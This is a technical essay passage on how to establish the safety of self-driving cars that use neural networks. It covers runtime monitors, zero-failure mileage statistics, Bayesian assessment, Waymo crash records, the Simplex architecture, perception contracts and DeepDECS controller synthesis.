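Defenders reply that the monitor can have a simpler task than the network it checks. FusionMonitor has about 35,000 weights and reads lists of positions and commands, not images. Some monitors need no network. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives a rule that a pedestrian detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames while a pedestrian is within 30 m. An engineer can read and test such a rule in the same way as the two-second braking limit.

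In 100 difficult simulated runs, the detector failed silently in 31, and the rule caught 29 of these. The rule raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6% per run. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the same requirement that the rule checks, which makes the catch rate less impressive.

In the two missed runs, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against this, but their version depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian, and a car on the road does not have that information. Similarly, the rule can flag a pedestrian's disappearance from the detector's output only if the detector found them earlier.

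Only some of a detector's errors are easier to catch than detection itself. Noticing that a tracked person has disappeared is easier than finding people in images. But noticing a person the detector never found is as hard as detection, and a monitor that could always do it from the same image would be a better detector than the one it supervises.

A monitor can be useful even if it is much less reliable than the whole system must be. If a detector fails once in 10,000 frames and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 frames. But the monitor has to catch 90% of the detector's own failures, and a monitor trained on the same images may miss the same things the detector does. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a team would need to see the monitor catch 29 separate failures without missing any. At one failure in 10,000 frames,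 the team would have to label about 290,000 frames to find that many.

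## Estimating failure rates from road and simulation testing

The monitor in the last example needs 29 catches in a row because a monitor that caught only 90% of failures would do this less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning works for a whole car. Testers can drive the car, count the crashes and calculate how high the crash rate could still be, without working out what the network will do with each image.

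### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails with probability $F$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$, which is close to $e^{-nF}$ when $F$ is small. If this probability is below 5%, a car that failed so often would rarely have a clean record, so testers can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

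$$e^{-nF}=0.05\;\Longrightarrow\;F=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a million miles without a crash, the limit is therefore three crashes per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Using the higher baseline rate of 1.34 for 2022, from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), reduces the distance to about 224 million miles.

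These figures are minimums because they allow no deaths at all. A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Stronger claims take far more driving:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
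| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

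This argument is older than self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that it was infeasible to do the testing needed for software allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ during a mission of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini took up the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate trigger for the earlier paper was a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

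Driving is an easier case than a system with a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a target about 270 times less strict. A large fleet can also collect hours much faster than a laboratory, but by then the cars are already driving among the public.

### Four assumptions behind the formula

The limit of $3/n$ holds for future driving only if the software stays the same, the test miles represent later use, failures are independent and the environment is stable.

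The assumption that the software stays the same fails most obviously. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new network every four weeks, so each version drives 20 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Combining the miles of all versions gives a much lower limit, but it applies only to the average across versions, most of which are no longer in use. The latest version may be worse than that average, since retraining can make the network fail in cases that the old one handled.

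Test miles may also differ from the miles that customers drive. If a fleet covers 275 million miles without a death but only 0.1% of them in fog, it has driven 275,000 miles in fog, and the upper limit on its death rate there is about 1,100 per 100 million miles. More driving in sunshine would lower the overall limit but not the limit for fog. Test cars also usually carry trained operators who take over when a failure seems imminent, as Kalra and Paddock point out, so a fleet may have no crashes partly because its operators prevented them.

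A thousand cars that run the same network and pass the same junction every day repeat much the same test, so ten million miles may amount to far fewer than ten million independent trials.

An unmodified network can become less reliable when its environment changes, for instance when road crews repaint lanes or a new kind of scooter becomes popular. The human baseline also changes. Kalra and Paddock give 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994 and 1.09 for 2013, while *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, without improvement.

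### Adding what is known before the test

Developers know something about a system before its first test mile. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and combines it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for very small failure rates, and two priors that fit the available evidence equally well may lead to different conclusions.

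Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$". It then considers every prior that agrees with those statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most $b$, the assessor's prior confidence in the stricter target $\varepsilon$ is $a$, and the car has driven $n$ miles without a failure. The lowest confidence that the assessor can end up with is

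$$\frac{a\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{a\,e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-a)\,e^{-bn}}$$

The worst prior puts all of $a$ at $\varepsilon$, where a good car is least likely to have a clean record, and the rest just above $b$, where an unsafe car is most likely to have one.

Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a vehicle's rate is at most a tenth of that needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 300 million miles, more than the ordinary zero-failure test requires. The reduction in test miles therefore comes almost entirely from the prior confidence, which someone has to justify with independent test results, the quality of the development process or experience with similar systems.

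### When the log does not record the kind of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how this method is affected when the records lack detail. Its example is a monitor that either allows or overrides a car's planned path. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse log records only that it failed.

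The assessor in the example starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in at most $1.09\times10^{-10}$ of its decisions, and needs 95% confidence in some looser limit. Until the monitor fails, it doesn't matter whether the log can distinguish the two types. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once, after about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions, and calculate how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence.

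| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | About $10^{10}$ |
| The type, and that neither type can be rarer than $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{13}$ |
| The type, but no minimum rate for each type | No number is enough |

A fleet of 1,000 cars whose monitors made ten decisions a second would need about 12 days for the first row and 32 years for the second.

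An assessor gets the most favourable result from the vaguest log, which records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Without a minimum rate for each type of failure, the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors fail only by raising false alarms. In that case, one recorded miss proves that the monitor is not a good one, and no later success changes that. A failure of unrecorded type never proves this, because it might have been a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and misses, and using the lowest result.

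A further analysis tested the assumption of independence by letting the chance of failure depend on the outcome of the previous decision. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rose as correct decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero. It fell because an extremely long run of correct decisions may come from an unreliable monitor operating in easy conditions. A developer who relies on such a run therefore also needs evidence that the conditions varied.

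The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into crashes per mile. They assume that someone has labelled every decision correctly. Correct labelling is hard after an override, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Their results apply only between significant software updates. They cite extensions that carry evidence over from one version to the next, but these require reasons to believe that the update was an improvement, which can be hard to find after retraining.

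### The record of driverless taxis

Fleets without drivers have now covered about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure for deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
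|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The human figures come from police records, exclude motorways, and are weighted by Waymo towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, but does not adjust the rates in the other two rows for this. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but the crashes come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data.

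*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and excluded 78% as too minor. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

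The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody in them, which partly explains why injury crashes were 81% rarer. Nearly half of the crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no data on mileage by speed limit.

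Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, which needs no mileage but gives no rates. Its results agree with the earlier finding that Waymo's intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen more than the rest. Waymo's latest figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In many rear-end crashes, the other driver hits the Waymo. In the two-vehicle cases that Teoh and colleagues counted, another car ran into the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo ran into another car twice.

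The evidence on deaths is still weak. There were no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but human drivers on the same kinds of road would have been in only about 1.1, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Over 271 million miles the expected number rises to about six, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately.

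### Why the record does not carry over to supervised systems

When a driver supervises the car, the crash rate measures the system and the driver together. Suppose that every 1,000 miles a system makes one mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000 of these mistakes. The car crashes once in a million miles, about a quarter as often as the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study. Without the driver, it would crash 1,000 times in that distance. If the driver became less attentive and corrected only 99% of the mistakes, the car would crash ten times per million miles with no change in the software.

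A supervised system can therefore have a low crash rate even if it could not drive alone. Waymo's results are not evidence that a supervised system is safe either, because they come from different software, sensors and roads. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied. Waymo's record includes a little human help, since its cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, but nobody sits in the car ready to brake.

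Estimating failure rates for supervised systems also takes many miles of driving. Before it approved Tesla's system, RDW considered 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of European driving. Even with no deaths, that distance would only put an upper limit of about 270 per 100 million miles on the death rate. RDW had other evidence, including its own track tests, but the mileage alone could not have shown that the system was as safe as ordinary driving.

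Developers can estimate what the software would have done alone by simulating the few seconds after a driver intervened as if the driver had not. The estimate depends on how the simulation models other road users' reactions.

### Making rare events common

A fleet drives most of its miles in situations that any competent system can handle. In scenario-based testing, engineers instead describe situations that matter, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and vary the speeds, distances and light in a simulator. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the operating domain is too large to cover exhaustively, so engineers have to choose which situations to test.

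In adversarial testing, a search program chooses the scenarios, changing them step by step towards a crash. *EvoEye* used this method to find cases that its collision monitor got wrong. The search is good at finding faults to repair, but the share of its runs that end in a crash can't be used to estimate the crash rate on the road, because the program is looking for crashes.

Importance sampling makes such an estimate possible when engineers know how much more often they have made each situation occur. Each simulated crash counts in proportion to $f(x)/g(x)$, where $f$ is the probability of the situation on the road and $g$ its probability in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps out late at one crossing in 100,000, and engineers raise this to one in two. If the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 runs, always after a late step, the estimated probability of a collision per crossing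 is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1000}\times 50\times\frac{0.00001}{0.5}=10^{-6}$$

Without the adjustment, the engineers would have needed about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions. But if pedestrians step out late ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is also ten times as high, and more runs will not reveal the error. A situation that nobody put into the simulator, such as the person carrying a mirror, contributes nothing to the estimate. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and colleagues that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating how much risk remains and judging how far to trust the simulator.

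Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. Real driving could not have produced this evidence so quickly. But the sample includes only crashes that people caused, so it omits any that only a neural network would cause.

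The weighting corrects for how often a situation occurs, but not for differences between simulated and real camera images. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in rendered images and 3% in real ones, the simulated miss rate is only a third of the real one. Engineers have to measure this gap for each condition because, as described earlier, simulated snow was a much better guide to real snow than simulated fog was to real fog.

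The gap between rendered and real images can also make a driving model rely less on its cameras, as Alpamayo 1.5 probably did in the simulator that Nguyen and colleagues used. Engineers can avoid rendered images by replaying real recordings, but once the simulated car brakes or swerves, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would see. The gap matters much less for planning software that receives a list of objects, although the simulated errors in that list still have to resemble real ones.

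### Whether a good record is a prediction

An analyst could have predicted the rate of injury crashes for Waymo's cars on city streets reasonably well from earlier data. Such fleet data are the most direct evidence against the premise that nobody can predict a neural network's behaviour on the road. Certification may need only this kind of prediction of the crash rate.

Frequent software updates weaken this reply less than the zero-failure formula implies. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with 64% in a 2017 study of Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessor, and 55% in a 2024 study of Waymo. The studies used different methods, but the advantage remained even though the software changed many times over those years. This is evidence that the company's process for developing and checking new versions works, which is more useful for judging the next version than the record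 of any single network. For common outcomes, testers can even check each version separately. If a version drove 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be 0.15 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.21.

In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The record covers one company in a few cities with little or no snow, and does not include motorways.

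The more serious objection is that testing can miss rare, severe failures. Suppose an update makes the network unable to detect people lying on the road, and a car encounters such a person once in 50 million miles. If each encounter is fatal, this fault alone kills people at almost twice the overall rate of human driving. Yet a version that drives 20 million miles has a 67% chance of never encountering the situation, in which case its crash statistics would look excellent.

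Uber and Cruise each lost their driverless programme after one severe crash. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. A low average rate of minor crashes would not have ruled out either event. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many cars are on the road. It adds that early use may help the cars improve faster, but that the public reaction to a crash could stop the industry altogether.

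Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough based on tests and a safety case. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether those decisions were sound.

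## Showing that the whole system is safe when the network errs

A new software version has hardly driven when its maker has to decide whether to release it, so the decision must rest partly on an argument about how the car works. A car may be safe whatever its network outputs, or as long as the network's errors stay within some limit, so this argument does not have to predict the network's outputs. The case against certifying learned components depends on the assumption that it does. To show that the car is safe without predicting those outputs, engineers can add a simple controller that takes over from the network, work out which errors the rest of the car can tolerate, or calculate the car's failure probability from the network's measured error rates.

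### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, an old design in control engineering, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one. In a car, a learned planner might do the normal driving while a verified controller that can only brake serves as the backup. A switch checks each of the planner's commands before the car carries it out. If a command could put the car in a state where the backup can no longer stop it in time, the switch rejects the command and the backup brakes.

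Suppose a stationary obstacle is $d$ metres ahead and the car is travelling at speed $v$. The planner orders an acceleration $a$ for one cycle of $T$ seconds, and the brakes can slow the car by at least $b$ metres per second squared. The switch allows the command only if

$$vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}\le d$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the cycle, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards. At 10 metres per second, with $a=2$, $T=0.1$ and $b=7$, the left side is 8.44 m, so the planner may accelerate if the obstacle is 9 m away. A tenth of a second later the obstacle is 7.99 m away and accelerating again would require 8.76 m, so the car brakes and stops 0.56 m from the obstacle.

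If the car can stop now, and the switch allows only commands after which it can still stop, then it can always stop. This proof does not depend on how the planner chooses its commands, so it still holds after the planner is retrained.

The weak point is $d$, which in many cars comes from a perception network. If the network outputs "empty road", the switch has no obstacle to check against and allows every command. The design therefore protects against a bad learned planner much better than against bad perception. It can protect against both if the switch gets its distances from an independent sensor, or if engineers know how wrong the network can be. If the network always finds the obstacle and never overstates the distance by more than 2 m, subtracting 2 m from each estimate makes the proof hold again.

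Braking is also not always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, so its simple controller would have to change lanes, which is much harder to verify than braking. A switch that intervenes too readily also makes the car useless. In *Centaur*, one planner hardly made any progress when every alarm led to a cautious path.

### Working out which errors matter

Subtracting 2 m replaces an open question about the network with a requirement on it. Assume-guarantee reasoning derives such requirements systematically. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied it to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. They split the system into a part $M_1$, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and a part $M_2$, the camera and the network. If $P$ is the safety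 property and $A$ an assumption about what perception reports, the rule is

$$\frac{\langle A,M_1,P\rangle\qquad\langle \text{true},M_2,A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},M_1\,\|\,M_2,P\rangle}$$

The first expression above the line means that any system that contains $M_1$ and satisfies $A$ is safe. The second means that the camera and network satisfy $A$ without further conditions. If both hold, the complete system is safe. Engineers call a requirement like $A$ a perception contract.

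Păsăreanu and colleagues generate the assumption $A$ by computer. They first check the controller with perfect perception, so that any failure at this stage comes from a fault in the controller or the model of the aircraft. Then they mark the failure states and, working backwards, every situation in which no report from perception can prevent a failure. $A$ forbids exactly the reports that lead to a marked situation. It is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a network satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe.

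A toy example shows how such an assumption differs from requiring the network to be accurate. Suppose a car is at the left, centre or right of its lane. The controller steers one place to the right when the network reports "left", one place to the left when it reports "right", and straight ahead when it reports "centre". The car leaves the lane only if it steers left when already at the left, or right when already at the right. The assumption therefore rules out only the report "right" when the car is at the left and "left" when it is at the right. A network that always reports "centre" satisfies this assumption, even though it is wrong whenever the car is off centre. A network that is right 99.9% of the time still violates it if its remaining reports confuse left with right.

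The safety argument still requires the real camera and network to satisfy the assumption $A$. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe mathematically everything the camera might record. They suggest training and testing the network specifically against the errors that $A$ forbids, which gives developers part of the specification that perception networks usually lack. They also suggest that the vehicle check $A$ with a run-time monitor.

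The assumption compares the reported position with the true one, but the monitor has access only to the report. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate a version of the assumption that uses only reports, which can be stricter. Suppose that in the toy example a single gust can push the car one place sideways at an unknown moment. If the network then reports "left", the car may be at the left, and steering right is correct. But the gust may have pushed it to the right, and steering right would then take it out of the lane. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to reject a report that may be true. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate how often such rejections would interrupt normal operation by calculating the probability of a violation from the network's measured error rates.

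A contract is most useful when the network always satisfies it. If the network violates it on one image in 10,000, the rule no longer applies, and the contract does not give the probability that the car will crash.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

A probabilistic abstraction is meant to provide that probability. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) used one in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* to study TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a picture to estimate how far an aircraft is from the taxiway centreline and which way it is pointing.

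They took images recorded in known positions and counted how often the network reported each possible position. Let $C_e(s,y)$ be the number of images with true position $s$ and report $y$ under lighting condition $e$. The network is then replaced in the calculation by a random draw with the probabilities

$$\alpha_e(y\mid s)=\frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'}C_e(s,y')}$$

For each report, ordinary equations give the controller's command and the aircraft's next position. Adding the probabilities of all reports that lead to the same next position gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the network's counts.

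Watson and colleagues built separate chains for bright and dark images, on which TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly 91% and 54% of the time. They calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each, if it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of about 90% or more:

| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case failure probability |
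|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the bright and dark images would give an error rate ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. The type of error also changes with the light. When the aircraft was on the line and straight, TaxiNet got both values right in 964 bright images and reported the aircraft as turned to one particular side in 44. In the dark, it got both values right in 499 images and made that same mistake in 621, so the controller would keep correcting in the same direction.

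The same method, applied to a simulated tenth-scale racing car with track segments in place of lighting, gave a failure probability of 33.8% for four left turns in a row and 6.9% for four right turns. Watson and colleagues point out that such a car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but need more work before it runs on an anticlockwise one.

Their calculation is compositional, meaning that they analyse each kind of stretch once and then combine the results. The analysis took 80 seconds for the aircraft and about six minutes for the racing car, after which new sequences cost almost nothing. They also prove a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody knows beforehand. If every kind of stretch fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and each leaves the vehicle in a condition good enough to start the next one, then $k$ stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most

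$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the bound is 9.6% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. The true probability may be lower, but long journeys need a very small $\varepsilon$.

A more serious weakness is that the chain draws a new error at every step, whereas real errors persist. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is $10^{-20}$. But if the network never detects one person in a hundred and always detects the rest, the probability is 1%. Using separate chains for bright and dark conditions removes one cause of persistent error from the averages, but causes that have not been separated out, such as a pedestrian carrying an unusual load, remain.

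### A network that watches the driver

Error rates can also help engineers choose a controller. Safe-SCAD, a project of the University of York, the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University, used them this way for Level 3 cars, whose drivers may do other things but must take over on request. Its network observes the driver instead of the road.

*DeepTake* (2020) describes a network that predicts how a driver will respond to a takeover request. Its inputs are measurements of the driver's body, a pre-drive survey, what else the driver is doing, and data from the car. It predicts whether the driver intends to take over with 96% accuracy, how quickly with 93%, and how well with 83%. The 96% means little if drivers rarely ignore a request, because always predicting that they intend to take over would then also be accurate.

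The researchers also checked the network with Marabou, a verification program that either proves local robustness around an input or finds a small change that alters the prediction. A slightly different heart-rate reading, for example, should not change the prediction from attentive to inattentive. A robust prediction can still be wrong, so an alert system has to allow for errors.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver-alert system. A neural network designed in the same project classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then decides which of three alerts to switch on (a light, a sound and a vibration), which gives eight possible combinations, including no alert. This cycle repeats every four seconds. The controller has to keep the driver prepared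 without giving so many alerts that they become a nuisance.

The data came from volunteers in a driving simulator. Each record contains the driver's eye movements, heart rate, electrical skin response, gender, perceived workload and stress, and any other activity, such as reading or using a phone. It also contains the car's speed, pedal and steering positions, and distances to neighbouring lanes and hazards. Calinescu and colleagues trained the network on 60% of the data, used 15% for calibration and validation, and kept 25% for measuring its errors.

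### From test results to an alert policy

The DeepDECS method starts by checking each prediction in the test data in two ways. It checks whether the network's confidence, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8, and whether the network is locally robust at that input to changes of up to 0.05 in the scaled measurements. In the tests, predictions that passed were right more often.

The two checks sort the test records into four groups, and engineers count the network's right and wrong answers in each. Calinescu and colleagues print such counts for their other application, a mobile robot whose network predicts whether it is about to collide with another robot. With the confidence check alone, there are two groups:

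| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Clear", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 | 43,379 |

To get a probability for the Markov chain, engineers divide each count by the total for its true situation. On a collision course, the network outputs "clear" and passes the check with a probability of $180/5{,}621=0.032$. The robot's model already contains the probability that a nearby robot is on a collision course, which is 0.25. Multiplying the two gives one transition:

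$$0.25\times\frac{180}{5{,}621}=0.008$$

So in 0.8% of encounters, the robot is heading for a collision while its network confidently outputs "clear". The corresponding figure for a correct and confident "clear" is $0.75\times25{,}095/43{,}379=0.434$. (The worked example in the paper divides by the totals within each group, which gives the accuracy of that group. The paper's formula requires the overall totals, since otherwise the probabilities for each true situation add up to 2.)

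Doing this for all eight counts shows how much each output is worth to the controller:

| Network's output | How often it occurs | Chance of a real collision course |
|---|---|---|
| "Collision", passed | 12.4% | 82% |
| "Collision", failed | 27.0% | 46% |
| "Clear", failed | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| "Clear", passed | 44.2% | 1.8% |

A controller that ignores the check would go ahead on every "clear", while a more careful one would wait unless the "clear" had passed the check. In the robot's model, another robot is nearby with a probability of 0.8, and the robot looks again after a wait. A short calculation with these numbers gives a collision on 2.8% of trips between waypoints for the first policy and 1.2% for the careful one. The careful policy waits an average of 0.81 times per trip, compared with 0.46 for the first. Both policies use the same network, with the same mistakes.

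The driver model works the same way. Each state contains the alerts that are on, the driver's true attentiveness, the network's prediction and the results of the checks. The probability of a transition is, for example, the probability that the driver has become inattentive times the probability that the network then outputs "attentive" and passes both checks. Each four-second cycle takes three steps in the model, one each for the system, the driver and the controller, so a 45-minute drive takes about 2,000 steps.

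A policy assigns one of eight alert combinations to each pairing of three predictions with four check results, which already gives $8^{12}$ policies, or about 69 billion. Calinescu and colleagues therefore searched with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best policies found so far, with a limit of 200,000 evaluations. For each evaluation, the program PRISM calculated the expected total risk and nuisance over the drive. A policy was acceptable if its risk was at most 100 and its nuisance at most 6,000. These totals are sums of scores that the designers assigned to the model, so a risk of 100 does not correspond to any number of crashes.

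The search produces a set of policies in which lowering total risk means raising total nuisance, and vice versa. Calinescu and colleagues compared this set with the one for a perfect network by averaging the distance, in risk and nuisance, from each policy in the perfect set to the nearest policy in the real set. The confidence check brought the policies much closer to the perfect set than the robustness check did, and using both checks was only marginally better than using confidence alone. When they ran the search as if every prediction were right, none of the policies it selected met both limits.

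Calinescu and colleagues prove that for any controller with a real network, some controller with a perfect network does at least as well. So if no policy meets the limits with perfect perception, improving the network won't help. They also prove that adding another check never makes the best available policy worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the controller can assume the opposite of its result. However, this second theorem assumes that the error rates are known. Each added check splits the test data into smaller groups, and the true error rate could easily be twice an estimate based on five wrong predictions.

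### When the test data do not match the road

The guarantee holds only if the test data represent the conditions in which the system operates, as Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a camera system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. The method may then select a policy that meets the limits in the calculation but breaks them in operation.

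The driver data raise the same problem. People in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, so they may respond to an alert differently from people on a motorway. If the training and test data included records from the same volunteers, the network may make more errors on new drivers than it did in the tests. The model also needs probabilities for how drivers react to alerts, and those will change if drivers get used to the buzzer and begin to ignore it.

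Even with perfect data, the limits apply to an average over many drives. If 99 drives had a risk of 0 and one had a risk of 10,000, the average would be 100 and the policy would be acceptable.

Calinescu and colleagues call the network's errors aleatory, and so irreducible, because the trained network no longer learns in operation. A team willing to retrain the network would call many of the same errors epistemic. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) takes this view and extends DeepDECS to remeasure the error rates during operation.

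Their robot is like the one above. In their initial test data, its network missed 10 of 210 collision courses, or 4.8%, and the model gave a 93.5% probability of completing a move without a collision. In a later sample with different inputs, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300 collision courses, or 92%. With the error rates from the later sample and the old controller, the probability fell to 78.8%, below the required 90%. A robot that always moved, whatever its network's output, would do slightly better, at 80%, because another robot is present and on a collision course only 20% of the time.

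In the extended method, the robot checks its network's recent accuracy at regular intervals. If the accuracy is below 90%, or the robot no longer meets its safety or time limits, a second copy of the software retrains the network on the errors, measures the new error rates and calculates a new controller. The first copy keeps the robot running in the meantime. Over about 150,000 simulated moves, with a network that had first learned from a tiny part of the input range, the results were:

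| Inputs during operation | Safe moves without repair | Safe moves with random guesses | Safe moves with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole range | 78.6% | 81.2% | 90.5% |
| Drifting away from the training data | 82.5% | 84.1% | 91.3% |

With the repairs, the robot met its 90% target on average. But that average includes the collisions before each repair, and the method needs errors to learn from. A slow robot can bump into things without much harm, but a car would have to discover its network's errors without hitting anyone. A 9% failure rate per move would also be far too high for driving in traffic.

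The model's two probabilities are also odd, because they can be reproduced exactly by counting a collision whenever the robot waits for another robot on a collision course, looks again and finds it gone. If those cases don't count as collisions, the same error rates give 98.7% and 79.1%. PRISM computes the right answer for whatever model it receives, so a mistake like this can go unnoticed in a verified calculation unless someone compares the model with the real system.

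### Designing for worse perception than the tests found

Engineers can also build in a margin from the start by using a conservative perception model, whose errors are at least as bad as those they expect on the road. A simple version replaces each measured error rate with the highest rate consistent with the data. For 10 misses in 210 cases, that is about 8% at 95% confidence, compared with the measured 4.8%. This protects against a small sample that happens to contain too few errors, but it would not have covered the rise in the miss rate of Fan and Lin's robot to 92%.

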